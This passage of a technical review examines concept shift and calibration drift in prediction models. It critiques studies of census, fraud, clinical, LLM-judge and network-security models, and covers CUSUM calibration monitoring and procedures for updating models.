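The frequency of concept shift also depends on how one divides people into domains. Liu and colleagues tested models across demographic groups in five widely used settings, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. They found that the models made only slightly more errors on the target group than the best model trained on that group, and took this as a sign that P(Y|X) is largely the same across these groups. That reading is too generous, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a predicted probability falls. If the risk for people with the same features drops from 40% in one group to 10% in another, "no" is still the best prediction.

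The eight-point threshold has the same weakness. In the two-hospital example, concept shift raised the calibration error from zero to 0.168 but lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the audit would have excluded this pair. The WhyShift percentages describe the causes of large accuracy losses. They don't measure how often concept shift miscalibrates a model, and that rate could be higher.

### TableShift and changes in label frequency

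In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 kinds of model on 15 yes/no prediction tasks from areas such as health, finance and education. They chose tasks on which well-tuned models lose a statistically significant amount of accuracy in the new domain, so the collection can't show how often models get worse. Most of the losses are modest, with a median of 5.1 points and only four of the 15 above eight points. They range from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting students' answers at new schools.

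Across these tasks, source and target accuracy followed a linear trend, with a correlation of 0.81. Gardner and colleagues pooled all the tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each pair of domains, so this need not contradict the WhyShift result. Pooled data can show a strong trend just because some tasks are easier than others. If every model scores about 90% in both domains on one task and about 65% in both on another, the two clusters form a line even if source accuracy doesn't help choose among models on either task.

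Source accuracy and the change in label frequency together explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy. This doesn't show that label shift in the strict sense causes most of the losses, because Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in P(Y), which they acknowledge is loose. Label frequency also changes under covariate shift if the target has more high-risk cases, and under most concept shifts. Some of the association is arithmetic, since a model that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate when 10% of cases are positive and 70% accurate when 30% are, whatever caused the increase. Methods designed to handle changes in label frequency did not remove the association.

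Gardner and colleagues did not try to separate the kinds of shift, and they expect almost every real case to be an unknown mixture of them. In some of their tasks, the kind of shift also depends on which features the analyst keeps. The hypertension task, for example, splits people into two domains by body-mass index (BMI). If BMI stays among the features, the domains do not overlap, and no amount of data can show whether P(Y|X) differs between them. If the analyst drops BMI, it becomes an unrecorded feature whose effect on blood pressure appears as concept shift.

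### A fraud dataset with no detected concept shift

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied a dataset of financial transactions, some of them fraudulent, in which most features changed but their relationship with the label apparently did not. Ozechi used the earliest 60% of the transactions as the training period and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. He or she then compared each of 376 features between the training period and each window using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Depending on the window, 54% to 70% of the features had changed significantly.

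Many of those changes may be tiny. The training period contains about 354,000 transactions, and with samples this large, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. But at least one feature changed substantially in every window, where the largest gap was 16 to 23 points.

To test for concept shift, Ozechi trained one classifier to tell the training period from a later window using the features alone, and another using the features and the fraud label. By Bayes' rule,

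odds of "later" given x and y = odds of "later" given x × P_later(y|x) / P_earlier(y|x)

If P(Y|X) has not changed, the last ratio is 1 and the label does not help the classifier. In Ozechi's data, adding the label raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point, from 69% to 70% in one window. A comparison with 200 random permutations gave an adjusted p-value of 0.81 for every window, so there was no evidence of concept shift.

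This is only weak evidence that the relationship stayed the same, because just 3% to 4% of the transactions were fraudulent. Suppose the chance of fraud doubles from 3% to 6% for every kind of transaction, and the features have the same distribution in both periods. With equal numbers of transactions from each period, the best classifier assigns the frauds to the later period and everything else to the earlier one. It is right in (6% + 97%)/2 = 51.5% of cases, compared with 50% without the fraud label. In the real data the gain would be smaller, because the features alone already gave an accuracy of about 70%, and the label would change the classifier's prediction only where the two periods were almost equally likely. A change that involved only a few of the 376 features would be even harder to detect, since each window contains only about 1,800 to 2,600 frauds.

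A second test used a random forest trained to predict fraud. The model's AUROC did not fall significantly in any later window and rose slightly in three, but a stable AUROC does not rule out concept shift.

The anomaly detectors that Ozechi mainly wanted to study did get worse, with the area under their precision-recall curve falling by 45% to 49% from the first window to the last, even for the detectors that Ozechi retrained. This measure also falls when fraud becomes rarer, but the fraud rate dropped only from 4.3% to 3.8%, too little to explain the decline. Covariate shift could explain it, because the detectors look for unusual transactions without using labels, and frauds may have come to look more ordinary. A change in P(Y|X) could too. The null result would be more informative if Ozechi had planted concept shifts of known size in these data and shown that the test could find them.

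### How many features a correction needs

Lyu and colleagues also studied the real outcomes in the three health datasets from their planted-shift experiments. They fitted SGShift's correction to the target data and counted the features required to recover 90% of the lost performance. The count was always less than a third of the features, and sometimes only one. For a support-vector machine that predicts hospital costs, six of the 64 features were enough to recover the whole loss.

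They also trained income models in one US state and tested them in another. In 87 cases, the model did worse in the target state. SGShift recovered the performance in all 87. Many of the corrections used less than 5% of the features, and all used less than half.

"Fewer than a third" could still mean 21 features in the cost data, or ten in the diabetes data. The income percentages are harder to interpret because the version of the income data that Liu and colleagues used has only nine features, so one feature is 11% of the total. A correction that uses less than 5% must therefore either change only the intercept or come from a table with more columns, perhaps one for each occupation. In such a table, a change for lawyers and another for teachers would count as two features, although both belong to one survey question.

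Lyu and colleagues checked whether simpler shifts could explain the losses in the health data. Reweighting by label frequency explained only one case, and less than 25% of the shift on average, which suggests that most of these losses did not come from a change in label frequency alone. Importance weighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of a loss and sometimes made performance worse. This result is less conclusive, because Lyu and colleagues think the samples were probably too small for the weights to work well. Some of the loss could still come from covariate shift if the target has more of the patients whom the source model already got wrong. A correction fitted to target outcomes would repair those errors too.

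### Few features or few mechanisms

SGShift is motivated partly by the idea that a domain change usually alters only a few of the underlying causal mechanisms. Lyu and colleagues say that their real-data results test whether a sparse correction is enough for prediction, not whether this idea is true. A sparse correction can be enough even when many relationships have changed. Suppose ten standardised features each have a correlation of 0.8 with the others, and the effect of every one of them on the log-odds rises by 0.1. Any single feature then accounts for 82% of the variance in the conditional contrast, and any two account for 91%, so a correction with two features would recover roughly 90% of the loss.

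The reverse can happen as well, as when a single policy weakens every predictor's effect and SGShift needs a term for each of them.

The 90% criterion also allows larger errors than it seems to. If performance is the Brier score and the whole loss comes from changed risks, the loss is the average squared error in the predicted probabilities. Recovering 90% of that loss leaves a tenth of the squared error, so the typical error is still √0.1, or 32%, of its original size. Predictions that were off by 30 percentage points would still be off by more than nine, and the remaining correction could involve any number of features.

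In the theory of causal prediction, P(Y | direct causes of Y) should be the same in every domain if the mechanism that produces the outcome has not changed, so a model that uses only those causes should transfer well. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested causal techniques on many tabular datasets and found that they did not improve predictions in new domains. It concluded that real tables of this kind are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions. One assumption is that the analyst has data on every direct cause, but a survey will rarely have recorded them all. The result is consistent with the missing-features explanation, but it does not show how many mechanisms changed.

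### Are the selected features the right ones?

Real data come with no list of the features that actually shifted, so Lyu and colleagues judged SGShift-K's selections by whether they agree with medical and biological research. In the COVID-19 data, the target patients are from January 2022, after Omicron had spread. Respiratory failure ranked first for every kind of model, with a negative correction. It still raised the odds of hospitalisation, but by less than in the old model. Abnormal breathing and other circulatory or respiratory signs also had negative corrections. These results fit studies in which Omicron infected lung cells less readily than earlier variants and caused less severe disease of the lower airways.

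The explanation is plausible, but comparing two periods cannot separate the variant's effect from the effects of other changes by January 2022, including those in vaccination, treatment and testing. SGShift-K also selected chronic heart disease, an age of 45 to 64, "insurance claims" and "primary diagnosis". Lyu and colleagues suggest that all four may reflect a larger role for illnesses outside the lungs. That makes sense for heart disease, but "insurance claims" and "primary diagnosis" sound more like properties of the medical record, and a change in how hospitals documented their patients would explain them at least as well.

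The second case study uses gene activity in B cells, a type of immune cell, to predict who has lupus. The source is 149 people of European ancestry, the target is 107 people of Asian ancestry, and the features are the 1,000 genes whose activity varies most. An XGBoost model had an AUC of 1.0 in the source and 0.84 in the target. SGShift-K selected six genes, all with negative corrections.

A perfect AUC with so few people and so many genes suggests that the European figure includes people from the model's training set. If so, overfitting explains some of the drop to 0.84, and the model would also do worse on new European patients. The selection problem is also much harder than in the planted-shift experiments. The largest of those had 500 features and 1,000 target cases, while this study has twice as many features and about a tenth as many target cases.

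SGShift-K is supposed to find genes whose relationship with lupus has changed, but most of the biological support for the six genes suggests covariate shift, a difference in the distribution of the features. Two of the genes differ in activity between the ancestries, and the other four have links to genetic variants that are common in Europeans but rare in East Asians. The interferon evidence is more relevant. Interferons are signalling proteins whose activity tends to be high in lupus, and people of Asian ancestry have higher background levels, so the same reading could indicate disease in one group and be normal in the other. Lyu and colleagues connect this explanation to only one of the six genes, and they caution that SGShift is not designed to identify causal mechanisms.

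How impressive it is that all six genes have some support depends on how many of the other 994 do. Six randomly chosen genes would all have a comparable link to ancestry about 1.6% of the time if half of all the genes have one, and 53% of the time if 90% do. The share could well be high, because any of several kinds of evidence counted as support. Lyu and colleagues could have estimated it by searching the literature in the same way for randomly chosen genes, ideally without knowing which ones SGShift-K had selected.

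Agreement between different analyses is somewhat better evidence. For the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, Namkoong identified income as the feature whose relationship with public insurance changes most, and the hierarchical decomposition of Feng and colleagues also gave income the largest share. A prediction that someone can check outside the data is better still. Singh and colleagues made such a check when SHIFT pointed them to the count of emergency-department visits.

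## Calibration measured after a domain change: clinical models, language-model judges and monitors

The census audits measured accuracy rather than calibration. Most evidence on calibration comes from medicine, where researchers have compared predicted with observed risks across many years and hospitals.

### Kidney-injury models over nine years

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. They trained the models on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, using common regression and machine-learning methods, and tested them on the following nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but increasingly overpredicted that risk, though the overprediction stayed small in the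 machine-learning models.

In a thesis on the same work, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) compared this drift with changes in the patients. Overprediction rose as kidney injury became rarer. The seven models' calibration also diverged, at the same time as the associations between predictors and outcome changed.

If a well-fitted model increasingly overpredicts risk, then risk has fallen by more than the features implied, which is evidence of a change in P(Y|X). Better care could cause such a change, and so could unrecorded improvements in patients' health. Davis therefore measured concept shift, in the form of changed associations. Its role in the miscalibration is inferred from timing, with only nine later years to compare, and we cannot tell from timing alone which predictor was responsible.

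The thesis also covers models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) trained these models on 2006 admissions in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*. A changing patient mix harmed calibration less in the random forest, the neural network and a logistic regression with a penalty on squared coefficients than in the other models. These three methods may have estimated the relationship between features and mortality in the source data more accurately. Errors in that estimate cause all the miscalibration when only the patient mix changes, but making them smaller would not protect a model from concept shift.

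*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, seems to favour regression instead. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1 in later periods, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The two results are compatible, because a model that overstates everyone's odds by the same factor keeps a slope of 1. The lower slopes of the tree models could also come from overfitting, which would have been there from the start. (The review needs some care on this point. It gives a random forest's slope of 1.412 as an example of overfitting, but overfitting pushes a slope below 1.)

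### Changed patients or changed coefficients

*External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) describes a procedure for separating a change in patient mix from a change in the relationship between predictors and outcome. The procedure compares the old model's performance in the target domain with two benchmarks.

1. Take the target patients and simulate their outcomes from the old model's own predictions, as if every coefficient were still right. The model's performance on these simulated outcomes is what one should expect from the new patient mix alone.
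2. Refit the coefficients to the real target outcomes. The refitted model's performance shows how well these predictors can do in the target.

In the two-hospital example, the model's AUROC falls from 0.768 at the first hospital to 0.619 at the second. The patients' features have the same distribution at both hospitals, so the AUROC on simulated outcomes is again 0.768 and patient mix explains none of the fall. Refitting the model raises the AUROC only to 0.649, so most of the fall would remain even after a perfect correction. This is because referral is less predictive of a patient's risk at the second hospital, and long stays are harder to predict there.

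Now suppose the relationship stays the same and the second hospital receives 90% of its patients by referral. The AUROC falls to 0.674, which equals both benchmarks. The model is still perfectly calibrated, and the lower AUROC is not a sign of concept shift.

For calibration, the simulated benchmark always has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so any real departure means that the model is wrong for these patients. The model may already have been wrong in the source domain, because it overfit or missed a nonlinear effect, and only a check on new source patients can rule that out. Comparing the refitted coefficient for each predictor with the old one would also identify features that may have shifted, but with few target outcomes, most of the differences would be noise.

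In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies of clinical prediction models*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) test how much a new group of patients differs from the group the model was developed on. They train a classifier to predict a patient's group from their features and outcome. If the classifier does little better than chance, good performance in the new group shows only that the model works on more patients of the same kind. If the classifier separates the groups easily, good performance is evidence that the model transfers. Their framework also compares the average and spread of the model's log-odds in the two groups, since a wider spread makes patients easier to rank.

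### Models at other hospitals

Epic's sepsis model, the best-known failure of a deployed clinical model, is harder to interpret. Epic, a software company, developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals then adopted it (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The researchers found "poor discrimination and calibration", but Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

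Part of the disagreement was about the label. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says his team and Epic defined the onset of sepsis differently, and that Epic relied on billing codes. A new definition of the outcome changes P(Y|X) even if the patients and their care stay the same. A search for shifted features would still return the features that predict the cases on which the two definitions disagree.

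Patient mix may matter too. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. These comparisons show that the model transferred badly. Concept shift is one plausible reason among several, but the comparisons do not link it to any feature.

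*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a recent, extreme case of miscalibration in a random forest that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. At one outside centre, the model's AUROC was close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and the number of cases was only 0.613 times what it predicted. With that slope, two patients whose predicted odds differ by a factor of ten have real odds that differ by a factor of about two. The same caution applies here, since overfitting alone could produce a low slope, so these figures establish miscalibration but not concept shift.

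Studies that follow models over time have a better chance of finding the cause. *Validation is not enough* tracked several clinical systems after deployment and found that calibration consistently worsened before ranking did, and by more. The decline was more strongly associated with rising numbers of missing inputs, data delays and changes in which features were available than with patients' demographics or outcome frequency. This fits a concept shift that involves no change in biology or treatment. If a hospital's software replaces missing laboratory values with normal ones, then as more values go missing, a recorded "normal" covers more patients who are actually ill. This mechanism is a guess based on an association, but engineers can check it, as they could check the emergency-visit count that SHIFT flagged.

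A model can also cause the shift. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a diagnostic model called T-MACS, points out that putting a model into practice changes both the patient mix and the associations between predictors and outcome. For example, if doctors give preventive treatment to everyone with a predicted risk of 40%, and the treatment halves that risk, the observed rate will be 20%. The model then looks badly calibrated because the treatment it prompted worked, and recalibrating it to 20% could lead doctors to stop that treatment.

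Miscalibration does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at different hospitals. AUROCs stayed stable over the years, while calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. A decision curve analysis, which weighs correct alarms against false ones at each risk threshold, found no effect on the models' clinical usefulness. For example, if doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, a patient whose true risk is 25% gets the same treatment whether the model predicts 25% or 40%.

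### Recalibrating language-model judges for new tasks

Afrin and Shihab studied what happens when a recalibration map fitted to a language-model judge's scores on one kind of task is applied to another kind. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returned a number between 0 and 1. The judges were prompted to rate how correct the candidate was, but Afrin and Shihab treated the rating as the probability that it was correct. If a judge followed the prompt and gave a half-right answer 0.5, they counted that as a forecast of a 50% chance that the answer was correct.

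The questions came from eight task domains, with 40 questions in each. Afrin and Shihab divided each domain into 24 questions and 16 questions. When a domain served as the source, they fitted the map on its 24. When it served as the target, its 16 provided a small labelled sample and its 24 tested the map. Each judge therefore contributes 8 × 7 = 56 transfers:

- eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, giving 448 transfers;
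- four stronger open models with 7 to 9 billion, giving 224;
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving 56;
- the first eight judges again, on answers from a different model, giving another 448.

The table shows the first 448 of 1,176. Its mean Brier scores are calculated from the raw score of 0.414 and the average change for each map.

| Map | Mean Brier score in the target | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
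| None | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature scaling, one source domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.336 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with a label-shift correction | 0.437 | 49% |

Forecasting 0.5 for every answer would score 0.25, better than every row. The raw scores were so overconfident that temperature scaling could help a lot just by pulling them towards 0.5. Of all the maps tested, only temperature scaling on 16 target labels averaged below 0.25. Platt scaling probably transfers worse than temperature scaling because its intercept carries over the source's share of correct answers. In a fifth of the source fits, its slope was nearly zero, so the map gave every target answer about the same probability, whatever the judge's score.

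The better judges had less overconfidence to remove, and Platt scaling worsened their Brier scores on average. The four stronger open models had a mean raw score of 0.299, which rose by an average of 0.018 after scaling. Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.232 to 0.284.

The audit mainly tested whether the accuracy gap predicts when a transferred map will fail. Accuracy here means the share of candidate answers that are correct, so the gap measures the change in label frequency between domains, not how well the judge grades. The gap's correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). On answers from the second model, the correlation was 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.34). The intervals are wide because the 448 transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight domains. When Afrin and Shihab calculated the gap from labels that also entered the outcome, the correlation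 rose to 0.44, so sharing labels would have made the relationship look much stronger.

The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 labelled target answers predicted the recalibrated error better than the accuracy gap did, for both sets of answers. This is unsurprising, since the Brier score measures the judge's error in the target domain directly. Calculating it requires no labels beyond those already needed for the accuracy gap.

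Afrin and Shihab also turned their lower bound on calibration error into a test that rejects a map if its error in the target domain must exceed a tolerance. To allow for chance, the test subtracts six margins of error from the gap between two proportions, which cannot exceed 1. With 16 labels from each domain, each margin is 0.44 and the six total about 2.7, so the test rejected no maps and could not have rejected any. On synthetic data with 1,024 labels, it rejected 13% of the maps with an error above 0.10.

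### What a failed correction shows

Importance weighting made no difference to Platt scaling in these transfers. To test whether this means the shift was concept shift rather than covariate shift, Afrin and Shihab constructed shifts of known types from the records of the 12 open judges. For three of them, they first estimated the probability of a correct answer at each score.

- Mild covariate shift: low scores become more common in the target, and the probability of a correct answer at each score stays the same.
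- Conditional shift: the scores keep their distribution, and each probability p becomes 1 − p.
- Label shift: the share of correct answers falls by 0.25, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers keep their distributions.
- Severe covariate shift: in both domains, 75% of answers with scores below the median are correct and 25% of those above it. High scores dominate the source and low scores the target.

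Weighting has to help in the last case because the Platt map can never fall as the score rises, so it cannot represent the true relationship. Its best fit therefore depends on which scores are common.

| Constructed shift | Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Correction with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
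| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The numbers are mean Brier scores in the target domain. The correction is importance weighting, except under label shift, where it adjusts for the new share of correct answers. Weighting works where it should, so a programming error does not explain its failure on the real tasks. However, it makes no difference under mild covariate shift, because the unweighted map already fits well. If weighting does not help, the shift could therefore be either a mild covariate shift or a pure concept shift.

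The explanation was different again on the real tasks, where the wording of the source and target questions had almost no overlap, so every source question looked about equally unlike the target. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, the weights were nearly equal, and the 24 source questions had an effective sample size of 23.9 by the usual formula. The weighted fit was therefore nearly identical to the unweighted fit and was not a real test of covariate shift. Missing overlap, inaccurate weights and small samples can each make weighting fail, with or without concept shift.

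Afrin and Shihab are less careful about label shift. They conclude that the natural shift "is not label shift either" because the label-shift correction made results worse on the real transfers. But the correction estimated the new share of correct answers from only 16 unlabelled scores, using a map fitted on 24 answers. It may have failed because those estimates were inaccurate, just as weighting may have failed because its weights were inaccurate.

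The audit shows that recalibration often transfers badly between tasks, but it does not show concept shift or identify any features behind it. Its data are also limited. The AUROC changed by 0.117 on average between domains, but if half the answers are correct, samples of 40 would produce an average difference of about 0.10 by chance. The two models that wrote the answers have only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Sonnet 4.5, the only large commercial judge, dates from September 2025. In the summarization domain, 65% of the labels came from a small language model of the same family and size as the main answer-writing model. Dropping the two domains with such labels left the correlation at 0.29, so these labels do not explain the weak result.

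### Control charts for calibration

A hospital or company using a model needs to know when the model's calibration has failed. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart for this purpose. Factories have long used these charts to detect small, lasting changes in a process. The adapted chart requires only the predictions and the outcomes, so it works for any model.

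The analyst first chooses a kind of miscalibration to look for, in the form

true log-odds = log δ + γ × predicted log-odds

Here log δ and γ are the calibration intercept and slope. With δ = 2 and γ = 1, for example, the true odds are twice the predicted odds. For each new case, the chart calculates W, the log of the outcome's probability under this alternative divided by its probability under the original prediction. It then updates a running total:

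S = max(0, previous S + W)

Suppose the model predicts 30% and the alternative is δ = 2, which makes the probability 46%. W is log(0.46/0.30), or about 0.43, if the event happens and log(0.54/0.70), or about −0.26, if it does not. When 30% is right, S falls by about 0.05 per case on average and stays near its floor of zero. When 46% is right, S rises by about 0.06 per case on average until it crosses a limit and the chart signals. Franck and colleagues set the limit by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the model's predictions, which shows how high S would go if the model were calibrated.

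In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 200 per time point, the charts ran for an average of 205 to 234 time points before a false alarm. With one case per time point, a chart signalled after an average of 37 cases when the true odds were twice the predicted odds, and after 28 when the calibration slope fell to 0.5. Each chart was set to detect exactly the change that had occurred, which is the most favourable test.

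Franck and colleagues trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals without any pictures of planes or birds, recalibrated it, and monitored it on 7,500 further images. A chart designed to detect a slope of 0.5 gave no signal during the first 3,500. After that, half of the images showed planes or birds, and the chart signalled 33 images into the change. A chart for higher odds also detected the change. The charts for lower odds and for a slope of 2 did not, because outcomes that contradict the chosen alternative push S back towards zero. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of change to expect should run all four charts, although this produces more false alarms.

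Charts of this kind cannot detect some changes. In the earlier example, where opposite changes in two groups cancel out, predictions and outcomes look exactly as they would for a calibrated model. Separate charts for each group would reveal the problem. At the two hospitals, a chart designed to detect odds at half their predicted value would rise by about 0.18 per referred patient and fall by about 0.03 per patient who was not referred. Charts for each subgroup could therefore point to referral, but only if the analyst had thought to split the patients by referral.

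The network failed on the planes and birds because they were unlike any images it had learned from. Despite the paper's title, this is not concept shift as defined here. A picture of a plane shows a vehicle whether or not the training data included planes, so P(Y|X) stayed the same. The chart detects miscalibration from any cause but does not identify the features behind it, so Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating after a signal. They suggest asking what changed in the model, the conditions or the kinds of cases.

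### Recalibration when a new kind of attack appears

Recalibrating on recent data, though still the obvious response, can fail, as a study of network security shows. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) trained a small neural network to tell attacks from ordinary traffic, using 77 statistics about each network connection in data from Monday to Friday. When the training and test data both included connections from every day, calibration error was at most 0.001. When the model was trained on Monday to Thursday and tested on Friday, the error was about 0.4, and competing methods did no better.

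Friday's test data contain a flood attack, meant to overwhelm a server with traffic, followed by a port scan, which probes a machine for ways in. During the flood, the network still ranked connections very well, with an AUROC of 0.99, and an isotonic map fitted on data from before Friday cut the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.056. During the port scan, the AUROC was 0.56 and the Brier score 0.539. The same kind of map lowered the calibration error only from 0.553 to 0.549, and a map fitted on the labelled flood data did no better. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score to 0.504, about twice the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

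These numbers arise because the training data contained no port scans, while 55.5% of the connections in this period were attacks. A network that gave every connection a probability of nearly zero would have a calibration error of about 0.555, almost exactly what Santillana measured. Data from earlier periods could not show that low scores now often meant an attack. Methods that estimate the new label frequency from unlabelled scores also failed. They put the share of attacks at 4% or less because they assume that attacks look the same as before.

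Santillana attributes the failure to strong concept shift, but his own results suggest that the network lacked training examples in the region where port scans fall. He argues that port scans look just like harmless traffic in these 77 statistics, which would mean that the same feature values had gone from harmless to dangerous. In a separate experiment, he left port scans out of the training data and the network ranked them worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.426. After he put examples of them back, the AUROC was 0.991, so the features must distinguish port scans from ordinary traffic quite well, at least within this dataset. This makes the case closer to the planes and birds than to a change in P(Y|X) where the domains overlap. The study did not look for shifted features, and without overlap there may have been no contrast to find.

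Two more passes over the training data, with the recent labelled flood traffic added, raised the AUROC on the port scan from 0.56 to 0.84, but the calibration error stayed at 0.55. An isotonic map fitted to the original scores with the port scan's own labels lowered the Brier score from 0.539 to 0.178, but those labels would have been available only after the attack.

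## Tests of remedies: what knowing the shifted features makes possible

The remedies for a hospital's miscalibrated model range from changing one number to withdrawing the model. Each has different requirements and suits a different kind of change. The label counts below are rough because they depend on how common the outcome is and how many features the model has.

| Remedy | What it needs | Diagnosis that points to it |
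|---|---|---|
| Adjust the intercept | Dozens of target labels | Everyone's log-odds have changed by the same amount |
| Recalibrate the score | Dozens to hundreds of labels | Risk still rises with the old score, but the reliability curve has moved |
| Correct a few features | Hundreds of labels, fewer if the features are already known | The change in risk depends on a few recorded features |
| Collect labels in an affected region | Labels to find the region, then more from inside it | Risk has changed for a kind of case with few labels |
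| Record a missing variable | New data, ideally from both domains | The populations differ in something unrecorded |
| Repair a data pipeline | Access to the code and the raw records | A feature's meaning or completeness has changed |
| Retrain | Often thousands of labels | Many relationships have changed, or labels are cheap |
| Withdraw the model | An alternative way to decide | The domains barely overlap, labels arrive too late, or even a corrected model ranks cases poorly |

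Clinical guidance follows the same order. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022), a review of published advice, reports that recalibration is often enough when the new data differ little from the old, while larger differences may call for re-estimating some or all of the coefficients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* adds that changing the intercept or slope works badly when the predictors' effects differ between the two samples.

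### What a map of the old score cannot repair

In the two-hospital example, the old score ranks referred patients without a chronic illness above unreferred patients with one, but the correct order at the second hospital is the opposite. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the score's order, so it can only give both groups the same prediction, which is wrong by 0.043 for each. Correcting for referral fixes all four predictions.

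The table compares these corrections, assuming unlimited target labels. The last row also gives the true long-stay frequencies. The avoidable Brier loss is 0.056, and the last column gives the share of it that each correction removes.

| Correction | Not referred, not ill | Not referred, chronically ill | Referred, not ill | Referred, chronically ill | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0% |
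| New intercept | 0.048 | 0.121 | 0.273 | 0.505 | 77% |
| Platt scaling | 0.141 | 0.195 | 0.264 | 0.347 | 94% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.119 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.378 | 98% |
| Correction for referral | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.182 | 0.378 | 100% |

By this measure, knowing that referral is the shifted feature adds almost nothing to isotonic regression, but it matters more for decisions. Suppose the hospital plans ahead for every patient whose risk is above 20%, which should mean the chronically ill. With Platt scaling, it would prepare for the referred patients without a chronic illness and miss the unreferred patients with one, so it would make the wrong decision for half of all patients. With isotonic regression, it would prepare for both groups and be wrong about a quarter of all patients. The new intercept also worsens the predictions for unreferred patients, which had all been correct.

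Even the perfect correction leaves the model with an AUROC of only 0.649. If the hospital needs to separate long-stay from short-stay patients reliably, its options are to find a better predictor or stop using the model.

### Choosing how much of a model to update

An analyst doesn't know in advance whether an intercept will do. Re-estimating everything can fix any change that the model's form can express, but with few patients it also fits noise. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose a way to choose for logistic regression. It considers four candidates: the original model, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a full revision of all the coefficients. It compares the full revision with each simpler candidate using a likelihood ratio test, which measures whether the better fit is more than extra parameters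 would achieve by chance. For a model with p predictor coefficients, the steps are:

1. Test the full revision against the original model, with p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, test the full revision against the new intercept, with p degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, test the full revision against the new intercept and slope, with p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, recalibrate; if it is, adopt the full revision.

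The order keeps the chance of updating a model that needs no update close to the chosen significance level. In simulations at the 5% level, that chance was 5% to 8%.

Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on three clinical models.

| Outcome | Patients in the new sample | Old model's intercept | Old model's slope | Update selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk prostate cancer | 278 | 2.58 | 1.01 | New intercept |
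| Death within six months of brain injury | 822 | −0.01 | 1.25 | Full revision |
| Serious bacterial infection in children with fever | 2,019 | −0.18 | 0.96 | Full revision |

The prostate model was moved from patients treated in clinics to men found by screening, and the share with low-risk cancer rose from 20% to 49%. Pure label shift would have raised everyone's log-odds by about 1.4, but the intercept rose by 2.58, so the distribution of features given the label must have changed too. The test found no evidence that any predictor's effect had changed (p = 0.40). This is close to a concept shift with no shifted features, and a new intercept was enough. A full revision overfitted. Its expected slope in new patients was 0.86, or 0.76 when the revision used only the first 100 men.

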